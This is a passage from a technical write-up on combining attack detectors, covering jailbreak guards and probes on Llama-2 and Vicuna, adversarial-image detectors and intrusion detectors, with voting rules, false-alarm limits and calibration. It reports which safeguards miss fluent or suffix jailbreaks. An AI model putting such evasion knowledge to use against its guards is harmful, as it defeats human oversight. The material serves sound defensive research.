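|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle-layer probe | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The likelihood filter stops every suffix attack because the suffix is improbable text, but it stops no fluent attacks because the sentences they add are normal English. On Llama-2, only the probes' rates changed. The middle-layer probe blocked 49% of fluent attacks, 93% of suffix attacks and 94% of plain requests. The early-layer probe blocked 44% of plain requests but still none of the attacks.

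When block rates differ this much between attack methods, the correlation between detectors depends on the mix of attacks. In an even mix of fluent and suffix attacks on Vicuna, the likelihood filter would miss 50%, the middle-layer probe 89%, and both together 50%, which gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.35. Within either type, however, the filter gives the same result on every attack, so the correlation is undefined. A builder should therefore count joint misses separately for each attack method.

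### What the model does without detectors

Some of the overlap between safeguards' failures comes from the model they protect. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the unprotected model and all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts, and counted a failure whenever the model gave a harmful answer. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the prompts, so both had a correlation of 1.000 with the unprotected model. They also had a correlation of 1.000 with each other, which came from the model's own failures rather than from a blind spot specific to the two safeguards.

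A high block rate can mislead in the same way. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model because it mostly blocked prompts that would not have worked anyway.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of the 100 harmful requests succeeded. On Vicuna, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, so the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards caused the agreement. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation between safeguards by 71%.

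The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, both before this adjustment (0.65) and after it (0.27). One would expect this of detectors that read the same network, but the evidence is weak because neither probe blocked any fluent attack on Vicuna and the differences between pairs are small compared with the uncertainty.

### More refusals than any vote can produce

A calculation from separate measurements can miss a lot, as the results on benign prompts show. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a benign prompt received no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model declined. With no safeguard, Vicuna refused 8% of the matched benign prompts. With a single safeguard, the false refusal rate ranged from 8% for the likelihood filter to 39% for the system prompt.

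The researchers tested each of the seven safeguards alone, and 60% of the benign prompts led to a refusal with at least one of them. If the seven had refused independently, that figure would have been 81%. A single system combining all seven refused 83%.

The gap between 60% and 81% suggests that the safeguards often refuse the same prompts. The model's own eight refusals presumably appear in every safeguard's count, but the independence formula treats them as seven separate sets. Counting those eight once and assuming independence on the other 92 prompts lowers the prediction from 81% to about 68%, so those refusals would account for more than half of the apparent overlap between the safeguards.

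The 83% agrees with the independent estimate only by coincidence. Applying the any rule to the separate results would have produced exactly 60%, but the assembled system refused those 60 prompts and 23 others that no safeguard had refused alone.

The additional refusals occur because the system prompt and the aggregator interact. In the assembled system, the aggregator's altered copies reach a model that the system prompt has already made more likely to refuse, and the two changes together can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. On 400 benign prompts from another collection, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly, the separate results covered 90% and the assembled system refused 99.5%.

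Detectors that only read activations, without changing the input or the network's computation, don't interact like this. Each gives the same output whether it runs alone or with the others, so the builder can work out the result of any voting rule from their recorded alarms. The builder can't do this for an attacker who optimises against the whole set. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks on the assembled system succeeded more often than the separate results implied.

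### Building the joint table

To measure a set of detectors directly, the builder can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside benign inputs and examples of each attack that played no part in training. Run every detector on all of them, at the thresholds intended for use.
2. Store one row per input, with a 1 or 0 for each detector. Add a column for the network's result with no detector: whether the attack succeeded or, for a benign input, whether the network answered correctly.
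3. Count how often each combination of alarms occurs, separately for benign inputs and each attack method. Five detectors have 32 possible combinations.
4. For each voting rule, add up the combinations with enough alarms.
5. Compare the results with the best single detector and with the independence estimate.

The following counts are invented, but they give rates similar to those of the CIFAR-10 detectors. Detectors A and B are near-copies trained on FGSM and BIM, and detector C is trained on Carlini-Wagner. The attacks are 1,000 successful Carlini-Wagner examples.

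| Detectors that fire | Attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 680 |
| A only | 20 | 20 |
| B only | 20 | 20 |
| C only | 430 | 130 |
| A and B | 40 | 50 |
| A and C | 20 | 10 |
| B and C | 20 | 10 |
| All three | 250 | 80 |

The any rule counts everything except the top row. The majority rule counts the bottom four rows, and the unanimous rule only the last.

| Rule | Attacks detected | If independent | False alarms | If independent |
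|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 80% | 87% | 32% | 46% |
| Majority | 33% | 43% | 15% | 9% |
| Unanimous | 25% | 8% | 8% | 0.6% |

In this example, the independence estimate overstates the any rule's false alarms and understates the majority rule's. The table also shows what each detector contributes. Without B, the any rule would stop flagging only the inputs that B alone flags, so detection would fall from 80% to 78% and false alarms from 32% to 30%.

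The builder can also use the column for the network without detectors to leave out failed attacks, which would otherwise make the detectors' results look more alike. The same column lets the builder compare false alarms on benign inputs that the network gets right with false alarms on those it gets wrong. This comparison would supply the count missing from Sperl and colleagues' test of ordinary misclassifications.

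Joint misses are rarer than single misses, so measuring them takes a larger test set. The 10 joint misses among 136 attacks for ACD and Snort are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 13%. Even if no attack in a sample of 300 gets past every detector, the true rate could be around 1%. Changing a threshold or retraining a detector changes which errors coincide, so the builder has to count them again. If the detectors' scores were saved, the builder can recount for a new threshold without rerunning the detectors.

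## Setting thresholds and a limit on false alarms

Comparing voting rules at fixed thresholds is misleading, because a rule that requires fewer alarms always catches at least as many attacks and raises at least as many false alarms. In the kerasExC estimates, for example, the majority rule caught far fewer Carlini-Wagner examples than the any rule but also raised far fewer false alarms. With lower thresholds, the majority rule would catch more of those examples but would also raise more false alarms.

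A fairer method is to choose a limit on the overall false-alarm rate, find the thresholds that just meet it under each rule, and then compare how much each rule detects. Engineers who combine the votes of many sensors already do this. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) defines the task as maximising overall detection for a prescribed overall false-alarm probability.

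### Five detectors and a 1% limit

Suppose five detectors each fire on a share p of benign inputs, independently of one another, and the builder accepts false alarms on 1% of benign inputs overall. Each rule then allows a different p:

any: 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.99^(1/5) ≈ 0.2%

majority: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.01, so p ≈ 10.6% (by trying values)

unanimous: p⁵ = 0.01, so p = 0.01^(1/5) ≈ 40%

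How these allowances affect detection depends on how the scores are distributed. Assume that a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that their mean is 0 on benign inputs and 3.61 on the detector's own attack. Such a detector catches 90% of its attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as the earlier specialist does. At threshold t, it catches a share Φ(3.61 − t) of its attack, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

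| Rule | Benign inputs each detector may flag | Threshold | Specialist's detection rate on its own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.2% | 2.88 | 77% |
| Majority | 10.6% | 1.25 | 99% |
| Unanimous | 40% | 0.26 | Over 99.9% |

The majority and unanimous rules let the specialist catch nearly everything, but an alarm under either rule also needs votes from detectors trained on other attacks. The next table gives the whole set's detection rate at the 1% limit, again assuming independence. Its first column gives the share of the attack that each of the other four detectors would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as a measure of their overlap with the specialist.

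| Each other detector catches | Any | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no overlap) | 77% | 6% | 3% |
| 9% | 79% | 52% | 35% |
| 20% | 84% | 82% | 64% |
| 37% | 90% | 96% | 85% |

For pure specialists, the any rule is still the only usable one. When the detectors overlap moderately, the majority rule does much better than it did at fixed thresholds. It now overtakes the any rule once the other detectors catch about 22% of the attack, whereas previously they had to catch about 71% for a majority vote to match the lone specialist.

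That advantage depends on the detectors raising false alarms on different inputs. If all five fired on the same benign inputs, the overall false-alarm rate would be 10.6% under the majority rule and 40% under the unanimous rule, instead of 1%. To guarantee 1% however the false alarms overlap, each detector may flag at most 0.2% of benign inputs under the any rule, 0.6% under the majority rule and 1% under the unanimous rule. At 0.6%, the majority rule's 96% in the bottom row falls to about 32%. A builder who wants to use the higher per-detector rates therefore has to measure first how often the detectors raise false alarms together.

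Ulvila and Gaffney made this kind of comparison for two intrusion detectors, using error rates similar to those of real systems in the 1998 evaluation. They assumed the detectors were independent, tried every pair of thresholds under each rule, and kept the best combinations. With a limit of one false alarm per 10 million sessions, requiring both alarms worked best and caught 36% of intrusions. At one per 10,000, the better detector alone worked best and caught 70%. At three per 10,000, acting on either alarm worked best and caught about 80%. So the best rule can change with the limit, even with the same detectors.

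### Dividing the limit under the any rule

Under the any rule, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the detectors' individual rates, so a builder can divide the overall limit among the detectors. With five detectors and a 1% limit, equal shares are 0.2% each. These shares keep the combined rate within the limit whether or not the detectors' false alarms are independent, and they are only slightly stricter than the 0.201% each that independence would permit.

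The shares can also be unequal, as long as they add up to the limit. Suppose one attack makes up 60% of all attacks and four others make up 10% each. Shares in these proportions give the detector for the common attack 0.6% and the others 0.1% each. In the normal-score example, detection of the common attack rises from 77% to 86%, and detection of each rare one falls to 70%. Averaged over all attacks, the specialists' detection rises from 77% to 80%. The division that maximizes this average, about 0.54% for the common attack and 0.12% for each rare one, adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

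To take harm into account, the builder can multiply each attack's frequency by the damage a missed case would do, then divide the false-alarm limit among the detectors in proportion to the results. But past frequency is a poor guide if attackers can switch methods, because they can move to the ones whose detectors have the smallest shares and so miss the most attacks. Equal shares are safer when the builder has no reliable frequencies.

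Adding a sixth detector reduces each detector's equal share of the 1% false-alarm limit from 0.2% to 0.167%, so the maintainer has to raise all five existing thresholds. In the example, each existing detector's detection rate on its own attack method drops from 77% to 75%. If the new attack would otherwise go almost undetected, adding the detector raises average detection once that attack makes up more than about 2.3% of all attacks. A near-copy of an existing detector takes the same share but improves detection little. If the maintainer keeps the old thresholds and gives the sixth detector 0.2% too, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises to 1.2%.

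With equal shares, an input that narrowly misses several thresholds raises no alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many statistical tests together, can catch such inputs. For five detectors and a 1% limit, it raises an alarm if one detector's score is in the top 0.2% of its benign scores, or two are in the top 0.4%, or three in the top 0.6%, and so on up to all five in the top 1%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) builds a detector of unusual inputs on this idea. The procedure catches everything that equal shares catch and sometimes more. It keeps to the 1% limit if the scores are independent, but some kinds of dependence can raise the false-alarm rate to about 2.3%.

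A strict share of the false-alarm limit greatly lowers a weak detector's detection rate. If the kerasExC scores followed the same normal shape, a share of 0.2% would cut the Carlini-Wagner detector's detection rate on its own attack from 72% to about 6%, and the FGSM detector's from 87% to about 19%. Dividing the limit better can't make up for detectors this weak.

### How many alarms are real

The limit itself should depend on how rare attacks are. If a share π of inputs are attacks, and the set has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, then

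share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table is based on a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are benign. The first two rows compare a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, which is the combined rate of the five pure specialists under the any rule, with a rate of 1%, both at 90% detection. The last two rows use the normal-score example, where lowering the false-alarm limit also lowers the detection rate.

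| Overall false-alarm rate | Attacks detected | False alarms per day | Reviews per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 900 | 48,951 | 49,851 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 1%, stricter thresholds | 769 | 9,990 | 10,759 | 7.1% |
| 0.1%, stricter thresholds | 527 | 999 | 1,526 | 35% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Changing the detection rate affects this share much less, because benign records vastly outnumber intrusion records.

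People also stop trusting a device that is usually wrong. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most would stop trusting the alarms by the time half were false. No one had run such experiments on computer intrusions at the time, so the share of false alarms a security reviewer would tolerate is uncertain.

In the original proposal, Sperl and colleagues send each alarm to a human expert. If a review takes one minute and a shift lasts eight hours, the 4.9% rate requires about 104 reviewers a day and the 1% rate about 23. The 0.1% rate requires three or four, but at that rate the set misses nearly half of the attacks. A builder can choose the limit based on the number of available reviewers, then check whether the set still detects enough attacks to be worth running.

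### Thresholds that fail on other benign inputs

A threshold keeps false alarms within the limit only on benign inputs like those used to set it. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts and 15% of a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The 26% figure comes from only 100 prompts, but its 95% confidence interval, 18% to 35%, is still far above the 1% target.

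Those two test sets are deliberately difficult, but ordinary traffic can cause the same problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read the internals of four open language models. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, raised false alarms on 12% to 27% of the prompts in the ToxicChat collection, depending on the model. Setting the thresholds on real-user prompts instead controlled false alarms better, but it also showed that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks from certain families.

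A single threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates for different kinds of traffic within one product. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for most of their experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations on the subject. They deliberately accepted the higher rates on security traffic by choosing a threshold that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question, and ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A service used mainly by security professionals would need different weights.

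Moving a detector's threshold doesn't always help. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors, including ProtectAI-v2, on benign documents and on attacks hidden in documents. The benign documents scored so high that keeping false alarms to 1% meant setting ProtectAI-v2's threshold to its maximum. At that setting, it missed 98% of attacks in one collection and 99% in another. The builder has to retrain such a detector with benign inputs of that kind or leave it out of the set.

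### Calibrating the combined rule

The limit on false alarms applies to the set's final decision, so the builder should calibrate that decision directly, on held-out benign inputs from the intended use. This accounts for false alarms that several detectors raise on the same input, without assuming that the detectors' false alarms are independent.

1. Divide the benign inputs into three parts. Keep all inputs from one user or conversation in the same part.
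2. Use the first part to put every detector's scores on a common scale. For a score s and n benign inputs, compute (1 + the number of benign scores at or above s) / (n + 1). A small value means that few benign inputs score as high.
3. For each input in the second part, take the smallest of the five values for the any rule, the third smallest for majority and the largest for unanimous.
4. For each rule, choose a cut-off so that 1% of the second part falls at or below it. Inputs at or below the cut-off raise an alarm.
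5. Compare the rules' detection rates on each attack separately, and choose one.
6. Run the chosen rule on the third part, count the alarms and compute a confidence interval.

The value in step 2 is a conformal p-value. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses these values to set thresholds for single classifiers of phishing emails. With n benign inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a share of 0.2% needs at least 499 benign inputs, and a stable threshold needs many more. The scores also need enough distinct values. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores when *ConformalGuard* used it to rate emails. A threshold set on an ordinary validation set had a 4% false-alarm rate instead of the intended 1%. Conformal calibration lowered this to 0.8%, but detection fell from 94% to 88%.

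For the check in step 6, 10 alarms on 1,000 benign inputs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the false alarm rate. With 100 alarms on 10,000 inputs, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%. For the upper end to fall below 1%, the set of detectors can raise at most 80 alarms on those 10,000 inputs, so the builder may have to aim for a rate of about 0.8% to show that the limit holds.

The interval covers sampling error but not changes in the traffic, which can matter more when the shares are small. If another 1% of benign traffic starts to resemble the attacks one detector is built to catch, that detector's false-alarm rate can rise from 0.2% to 1.2%, enough to exceed the overall limit by itself. The maintainer should recalibrate whenever the guarded model, a detector or the user population changes. Between recalibrations, the maintainer can watch for changes by tracking the total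 alarm rate, which takes little work. Since attacks are rare, a jump from 1% to 2% means either new benign traffic or a wave of attacks, and the maintainer can tell which by reviewing a sample of the alarms.

For language-model agents, the builder also has to decide what counts as one input. An agent that takes 50 steps gives five detectors 250 chances to raise a false alarm. If the limit is 1% per step, up to half of harmless tasks could trigger at least one false alarm. If an alarm stops the whole task, the limit should apply to whole tasks, and the benign examples used for calibration should be whole tasks too.

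### What an alarm should trigger

A false alarm that adds a line to a log costs much less than one that blocks a customer. Ulvila and Gaffney combine this cost with the frequency of attacks:

expected cost per input = (1 − π)f + Cπ(1 − d)

C is the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of acting on a false alarm. At the simulated air base, which had about one intrusion per 15,000 sessions, acting on an alarm from either of the two detectors was best when C was 500. When intrusions are this rare, the choice of rule depends almost entirely on C multiplied by the intrusion rate, so requiring both alarms would be best at the air base only if C were about 1.3 or less.

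If alarms are only logged, the any rule works well with a generous limit on false alarms, because nobody has to read every entry and investigators can search the log later. If people review the alarms, the any rule still works well when the detectors cover different attacks, but the limit has to depend on how many alarms the reviewers can handle. A larger model can examine doubtful cases before a person does. Kramár and colleagues sent prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash when their probe was uncertain about them. The probe and Flash together had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

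Automatic blocking needs the strictest limit on false alarms, because nobody checks the decision before it affects the user. The majority or unanimous rule can meet this limit when several detectors respond to the same attacks and their false alarms rarely coincide in measurements. If each detector responds only to its own attack method, the builder should keep the any rule and block only at a much stricter threshold.

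One set of detectors can support all three responses with several cut-offs on the same combined value. Bista and colleagues do this for a single classifier. They let an email through if its p-value is above 10%, send it to an analyst between 1% and 10%, escalate it to a specialist between 0.5% and 1%, and block it reversibly at 0.5% or below. Their 10% cut-off could cause nearly 5,000 needless interventions among 50,000 mostly legitimate emails a day, so another system should set its own cut-offs based on its traffic and staffing.

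## Comparing the vote with one pooled detector or a learned combination

A builder with examples of five attack methods can train five detectors and count their alarms. Alternatively, the builder can train one pooled detector on all the examples, or keep the five detectors and learn from data how to combine their outputs.

A separate detector for each attack may be the best available on that attack. The pattern of alarms may also show which attack is under way, and a maintainer can add a detector for a new attack without retraining the rest. A pooled detector is simpler, with one model, one threshold and no vote. It also trains on every attack at once, so it can learn whatever the attacks have in common.

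An advantage of the vote is that detectors can be added to it. Under the any rule, a new detector can't lower the detection rate on an old attack if the existing thresholds don't change, though it can add false alarms. A retrained pooled detector may get worse at an attack it used to catch, so the maintainer has to keep examples of every old attack and retest on all of them. Such small detectors take little compute to train, so most of the extra work is testing.

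Alarm patterns are less useful for naming the attack. The kerasExC detectors for FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool fire about equally often on one another's attacks, so their alarms don't distinguish those four attacks. Carlini-Wagner is easier to identify. If the detectors err independently, the Carlini-Wagner detector fires while the DeepFool detector stays silent on 50% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 9% of FGSM examples. The same pattern occurs on 20% of benign images. A builder who wants to know the attack method could train a separate classifier to name it and run it only after a pooled detector raises an alarm.

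### How the recommendation changed

Sperl and colleagues, who invented the design, changed their minds about whether to use one detector per attack or a single pooled detector. In their 2019 preprint, they recommend one per attack when describing the method, but call the pooled detector's performance "superior" in the results. In his thesis, Sperl again advises training one per attack and, unlike in the preprint, reports that pooling lowered performance slightly. He still recommends the pooled detector for use in the field, because the maintainer has only one model to train.

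The scores on individual attacks barely changed between the two works. In the preprint, the pooled detector already had a lower F1 than the specialised detector in 19 of 20 comparisons (five attacks on each of four networks). The exception was Carlini-Wagner on kerasExC, where the pooled detector scored 0.741 and the specialised one 0.733. The pooled detector's F1 on all attacks together changed much more. For kerasExC, it fell from 0.93 in the preprint to 0.77 in the thesis.

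The proportion of attacks in the test set explains the drop. If the preprint's mixed test set had five attack images for every benign one, its accuracy and F1 imply that the pooled detector caught 97% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 56% of benign images. The separate results for each attack give almost the same averages. With equal numbers of attacks and benign images, those rates produce

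F1 = 2 × 0.971 / (2 × 0.971 + 0.029 + 0.566) ≈ 0.77

The F1 scores of the five specialised kerasExC detectors confirm this. They range from 0.74 to 0.85 on the preprint's mixed test set. Recalculated for a balanced set, they range from 0.66 to 0.79, and all five match the thesis to two decimal places. On a test set with five attacks per benign image, a detector that flags everything scores 0.91, only 0.02 below the pooled detector's 0.93.

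### A pooled detector that acts like the any rule

The next table compares F1 scores from the preprint and adds the pooled detector's detection rates, recovered from its accuracy and F1 as before.

| Attack | kerasExC: own detector | kerasExC: pooled | Pooled detection rate | ResNet: own detector | ResNet: pooled | Pooled detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.85 | 0.77 | 98% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 92% |
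| BIM | 0.85 | 0.77 | 99% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 94% |
| PGD | 0.84 | 0.77 | 99% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 94% |
| DeepFool | 0.86 | 0.77 | 98% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 93% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.73 | 0.74 | 92% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 71% |

On kerasExC, the pooled detector catches 92% to 99% of the examples from each attack but also flags about 57% of benign images. The any rule with all five detectors has similar estimated rates. It would catch 94% of Carlini-Wagner examples and nearly all FGSM examples, and flag 64% of benign images. For the ResNet, the pooled detector flags about 35% of benign images.

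The likely cause is the mix of training examples. A detector trained on five attacks per benign image raises an alarm on doubtful inputs because most of its training examples were attacks. The ResNet results fit this explanation, because the false-alarm rate is lower there and the mixed test set seems to have had only about two attacks per benign image. If the training set had the same mix as the test set, the builder could correct for it without retraining by raising the alarm threshold on the score difference z₁ − z₀ from zero to ln 5, about 1.6, for kerasExC.

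A fair comparison has to use the same false-alarm rate for both designs. Sperl and colleagues didn't make that comparison, but a rough estimate is possible if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the earlier threshold examples. The table uses this assumption to estimate what the kerasExC pooled detector would catch at other thresholds.

| Detector or rule | Carlini-Wagner detected | FGSM detected | False alarms |
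|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, as published | 92% | 98% | 57% |
| Pooled, stricter threshold | 81% | 94% | 36% |
| DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner detector, if independent | 80% | 95% | 36% |
| Pooled, still stricter threshold | 71% | 89% | 24% |
| Carlini-Wagner detector alone | 72% | 64% | 24% |

On this estimate, the pooled detector does as well as the reduced set of two, and nearly as well as each specialised detector on its own attack. At the FGSM detector's false-alarm rate of 19%, the pooled detector would catch about 86% of FGSM examples, compared with 87% for the FGSM detector. The gap is larger on the ResNet, where the Carlini-Wagner detector catches 78% of Carlini-Wagner examples and the pooled detector would catch about 73% at the same false-alarm rate. Most of the specialised detectors' lead in F1 therefore seems to come from the choice of thresholds.

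On digits, the pooled detector is good enough without adjustment, because its F1 is at most 0.01 below that of each specialised detector. On a balanced test set, the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate add up to twice the overall error rate. For LeNet and FGSM, that sum is 3.8%, so the pooled detector's false-alarm rate can't exceed 3.8%. The any rule with five detectors could have a false-alarm rate as high as 9%.

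### Comparisons from 2026

Two papers from 2026 compare separate and pooled detectors more directly. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained one detector for each of six attacks on CIFAR-10 images, and a single detector on a mixture of all six. They tested each specialised detector on its own attack, with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the pooled detector caught every attack in the test sets.

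| Attack | Specialised | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91% | 100% |
| PGD | 90.5% | 100% |
| APGD-DLR, a stronger variant of PGD | 89% | 100% |
| Square, which tries random changes | 98% | 100% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs | 97% | 100% |
| SIA, which targets other networks through transfer | 99% | 100% |

In this comparison, each specialised detector was allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, whereas under the any rule all six together would have to stay within 1%. However, the paper gives the number of training images only for the specialised detectors, so the pooled detector may have had more training data. The test sets are also small, with 200 benign images for each specialised detector, so a 1% false-alarm rate means two false alarms.

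Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained a detector only on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested it on attacks that do not, then did the reverse. The lowest detection rate was 93%, for PGD. This favours pooling, since a detector trained on one group of attacks also detected most examples from the other. However, the percentages suggest that some tests used as few as 30 attacked inputs, and the attacks were strong and did not include Carlini-Wagner.

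Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, studied instructions for household robots. Some are dangerous in their wording, such as "ignite the curtain", and others only in their physical effects, such as "microwave an egg". Wang and colleagues call both kinds jailbreaks, but nobody altered these instructions to fool a model, so the results are only indirect evidence about attack detectors. Their pooled probe, PRISM, is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer at the last token. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 300 safe and 300 dangerous instructions.

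| Probe trained on | Dangerous wording detected | Physical danger detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous wording | 89.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Physical danger | 68.1% | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 93.8% | 81.3% | 13.7% |

The pooled probe catches more attacks of each kind than the probe made for that kind, but it also has far more false alarms. The separate probes' false-alarm rates of 0.0% are suspicious because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually separate those examples perfectly. A rate of 0.0% would therefore be expected if the safe instructions came from the probe's own training set. The table can't show which design is better. That would require comparing the probes on new safe instructions at equal false-alarm rates.

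The same paper has a more informative result about combining detectors. Wang and colleagues reduced each instruction to two scores, one for each kind of danger, by measuring how far its activations lay along the average direction for that kind. A boundary learned from both scores misclassified 148 of the 600 instructions, while the individual scores misclassified 163 and 159. PRISM, which reads all the activations in the same layer, misclassified about 83. Reducing the activations to one score per kind of danger discarded information that a pooled probe could use. Some of that information was probably about vocabulary, because a classifier that only counted words was right 79.8% of the time.

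For prompt injections, the *BASIS* results also favour pooling slightly, since the probe trained on all six types had the lowest log-loss.

### Logistic regression over the scores

A builder who keeps separate detectors can still avoid some of the information loss in a vote. An alarm hides whether a detector was nearly certain or barely over its threshold. ENAD, the system from Craighero and colleagues, keeps the scores and learns a weight for each one:

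p(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β₁₂s₁₂)))

The twelve scores come from three detectors at four layers of the guarded network. One detector measures the distance from the average activations of each class, adjusted for how much those activations vary. Another estimates how many dimensions the neighbouring activations occupy, and the third draws a boundary around benign activations. The detectors differ in method, and none is assigned to a particular attack. Training finds the weights on the scores that best separate labelled attacks from benign inputs, and the system raises an alarm when the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5.

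The same formula works for one detector per attack, with the five score differences z₁ − z₀ as inputs. Fitting it requires held-out benign inputs and held-out examples of every attack, because detectors tend to be overconfident on their own training data. The held-out set doesn't have to be large, since the regression learns only five weights and a constant. If two detectors are nearly identical, the regression can divide the weight between them, whereas a vote counts both in full.

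Learned weights work well when the attack is known. Craighero and colleagues fitted ENAD separately for each combination of four attacks, two networks and three image datasets. It had the highest AUROC in 22 of the 24 cases, including one tie. For DeepFool on DenseNet with CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 89.4, compared with 85.2 for its best component detector.

With weights fitted only to FGSM, ENAD had the highest AUROC in just 7 of 18 tests on the other attacks. On photographs of house numbers, it scored lower in all six tests than one of its components, the detector that draws a boundary around benign activations. The formula explains why. A detector that is useless against the known attacks gets a weight close to zero, so the combination ignores it even when it is the most useful one against a new attack. Craighero and colleagues suggest averaging or voting as possible remedies for unknown attacks.

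### Minimax aggregation

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, avoid learning weights from attack examples. Each detector k gives a probability qₖ that the input is an attack, and the combined probability is a weighted average:

q* = w₁q₁ + … + w_K q_K

The method finds new weights for every input by maximising

H(q*) − (w₁H(q₁) + … + w_K H(q_K))

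where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) measures how uncertain a probability is. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The resulting q* minimises the largest divergence between any one detector's probability and the combined one, hence the name minimax. The system raises an alarm if q* exceeds a threshold γ.

The formula has a consequence that matters for a set of specialists. The divergence grows as a detector's probability moves away from q* in either direction, so only the lowest and highest probabilities determine the result. If these are a and b, the solution is

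ln(q* / (1 − q*)) = (H(a) − H(b)) / (b − a)

Suppose one specialist gives a probability of 0.9 and the other four give 0.05. The combined probability q* is 0.46, well above the plain average of 0.22, so the four low outputs do not cancel the high one. But q* is also 0.46 if four detectors give 0.9 and one gives 0.05. With a threshold of 0.4, both inputs raise an alarm, and with a threshold of 0.5, neither does. So when the detectors' outputs are all near 0 or 1, the method can reproduce the any rule or the unanimous rule, but not the majority rule.

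Granese and colleagues combined four small detectors that read the network's final class scores. They trained each one on PGD examples made with a different loss function. This comes close to one detector per attack, though all four attacks belong to the same family. In tests, they attacked each image in several ways at once and counted a success only if the system detected every version. With 13 simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10 images, the combination had an AUROC of 88.9, compared with 9.4 for NSS, an existing detector that uses image statistics.

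On Carlini-Wagner examples, which none of the four detectors was trained on, the AUROC was 53.4, barely better than guessing. Catching 95% of these attacks would have meant flagging 92% of benign images. Adding NSS as a fifth detector raised the AUROC only to 54.1. The method needs no attack data to set the weights, but no choice of weights can help when none of the detectors picks up the attack. The main experiments don't compare the method with a simple vote, so they don't show how much of the gain over single detectors comes from the minimax weights.

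### A likelihood ratio for each pattern of alarms

Some systems expose only alarms, not scores. In 2008, Gu, Cárdenas and Lee, in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed how to choose the best rule for such alarms. For each pattern y, such as "detector 1 fires and detector 2 doesn't", the builder computes

ℓ(y) = P(y | attack) / P(y | benign)

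The system raises an alarm if ℓ(y) exceeds a threshold τ. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same patterns detects more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Five detectors can produce 32 patterns, which allow about 4.3 billion combination rules, but Gu and colleagues show that the builder needs at most 33 of those rules to cover every trade-off between detection and false alarms.

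For example, suppose that half of the attacks on kerasExC are FGSM and half are Carlini-Wagner, and that the two detectors in its set, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, err independently on each kind of input. Both detectors would fire on 0.86 × 0.64 = 55% of FGSM examples and 0.30 × 0.72 = 22% of Carlini-Wagner examples, an average of 38.3%. Both would also fire on 0.16 × 0.24 = 3.8% of benign images. The rates for the other alarm patterns can be calculated the same way.

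| Detectors that fire | Attacks | Benign | Ratio ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
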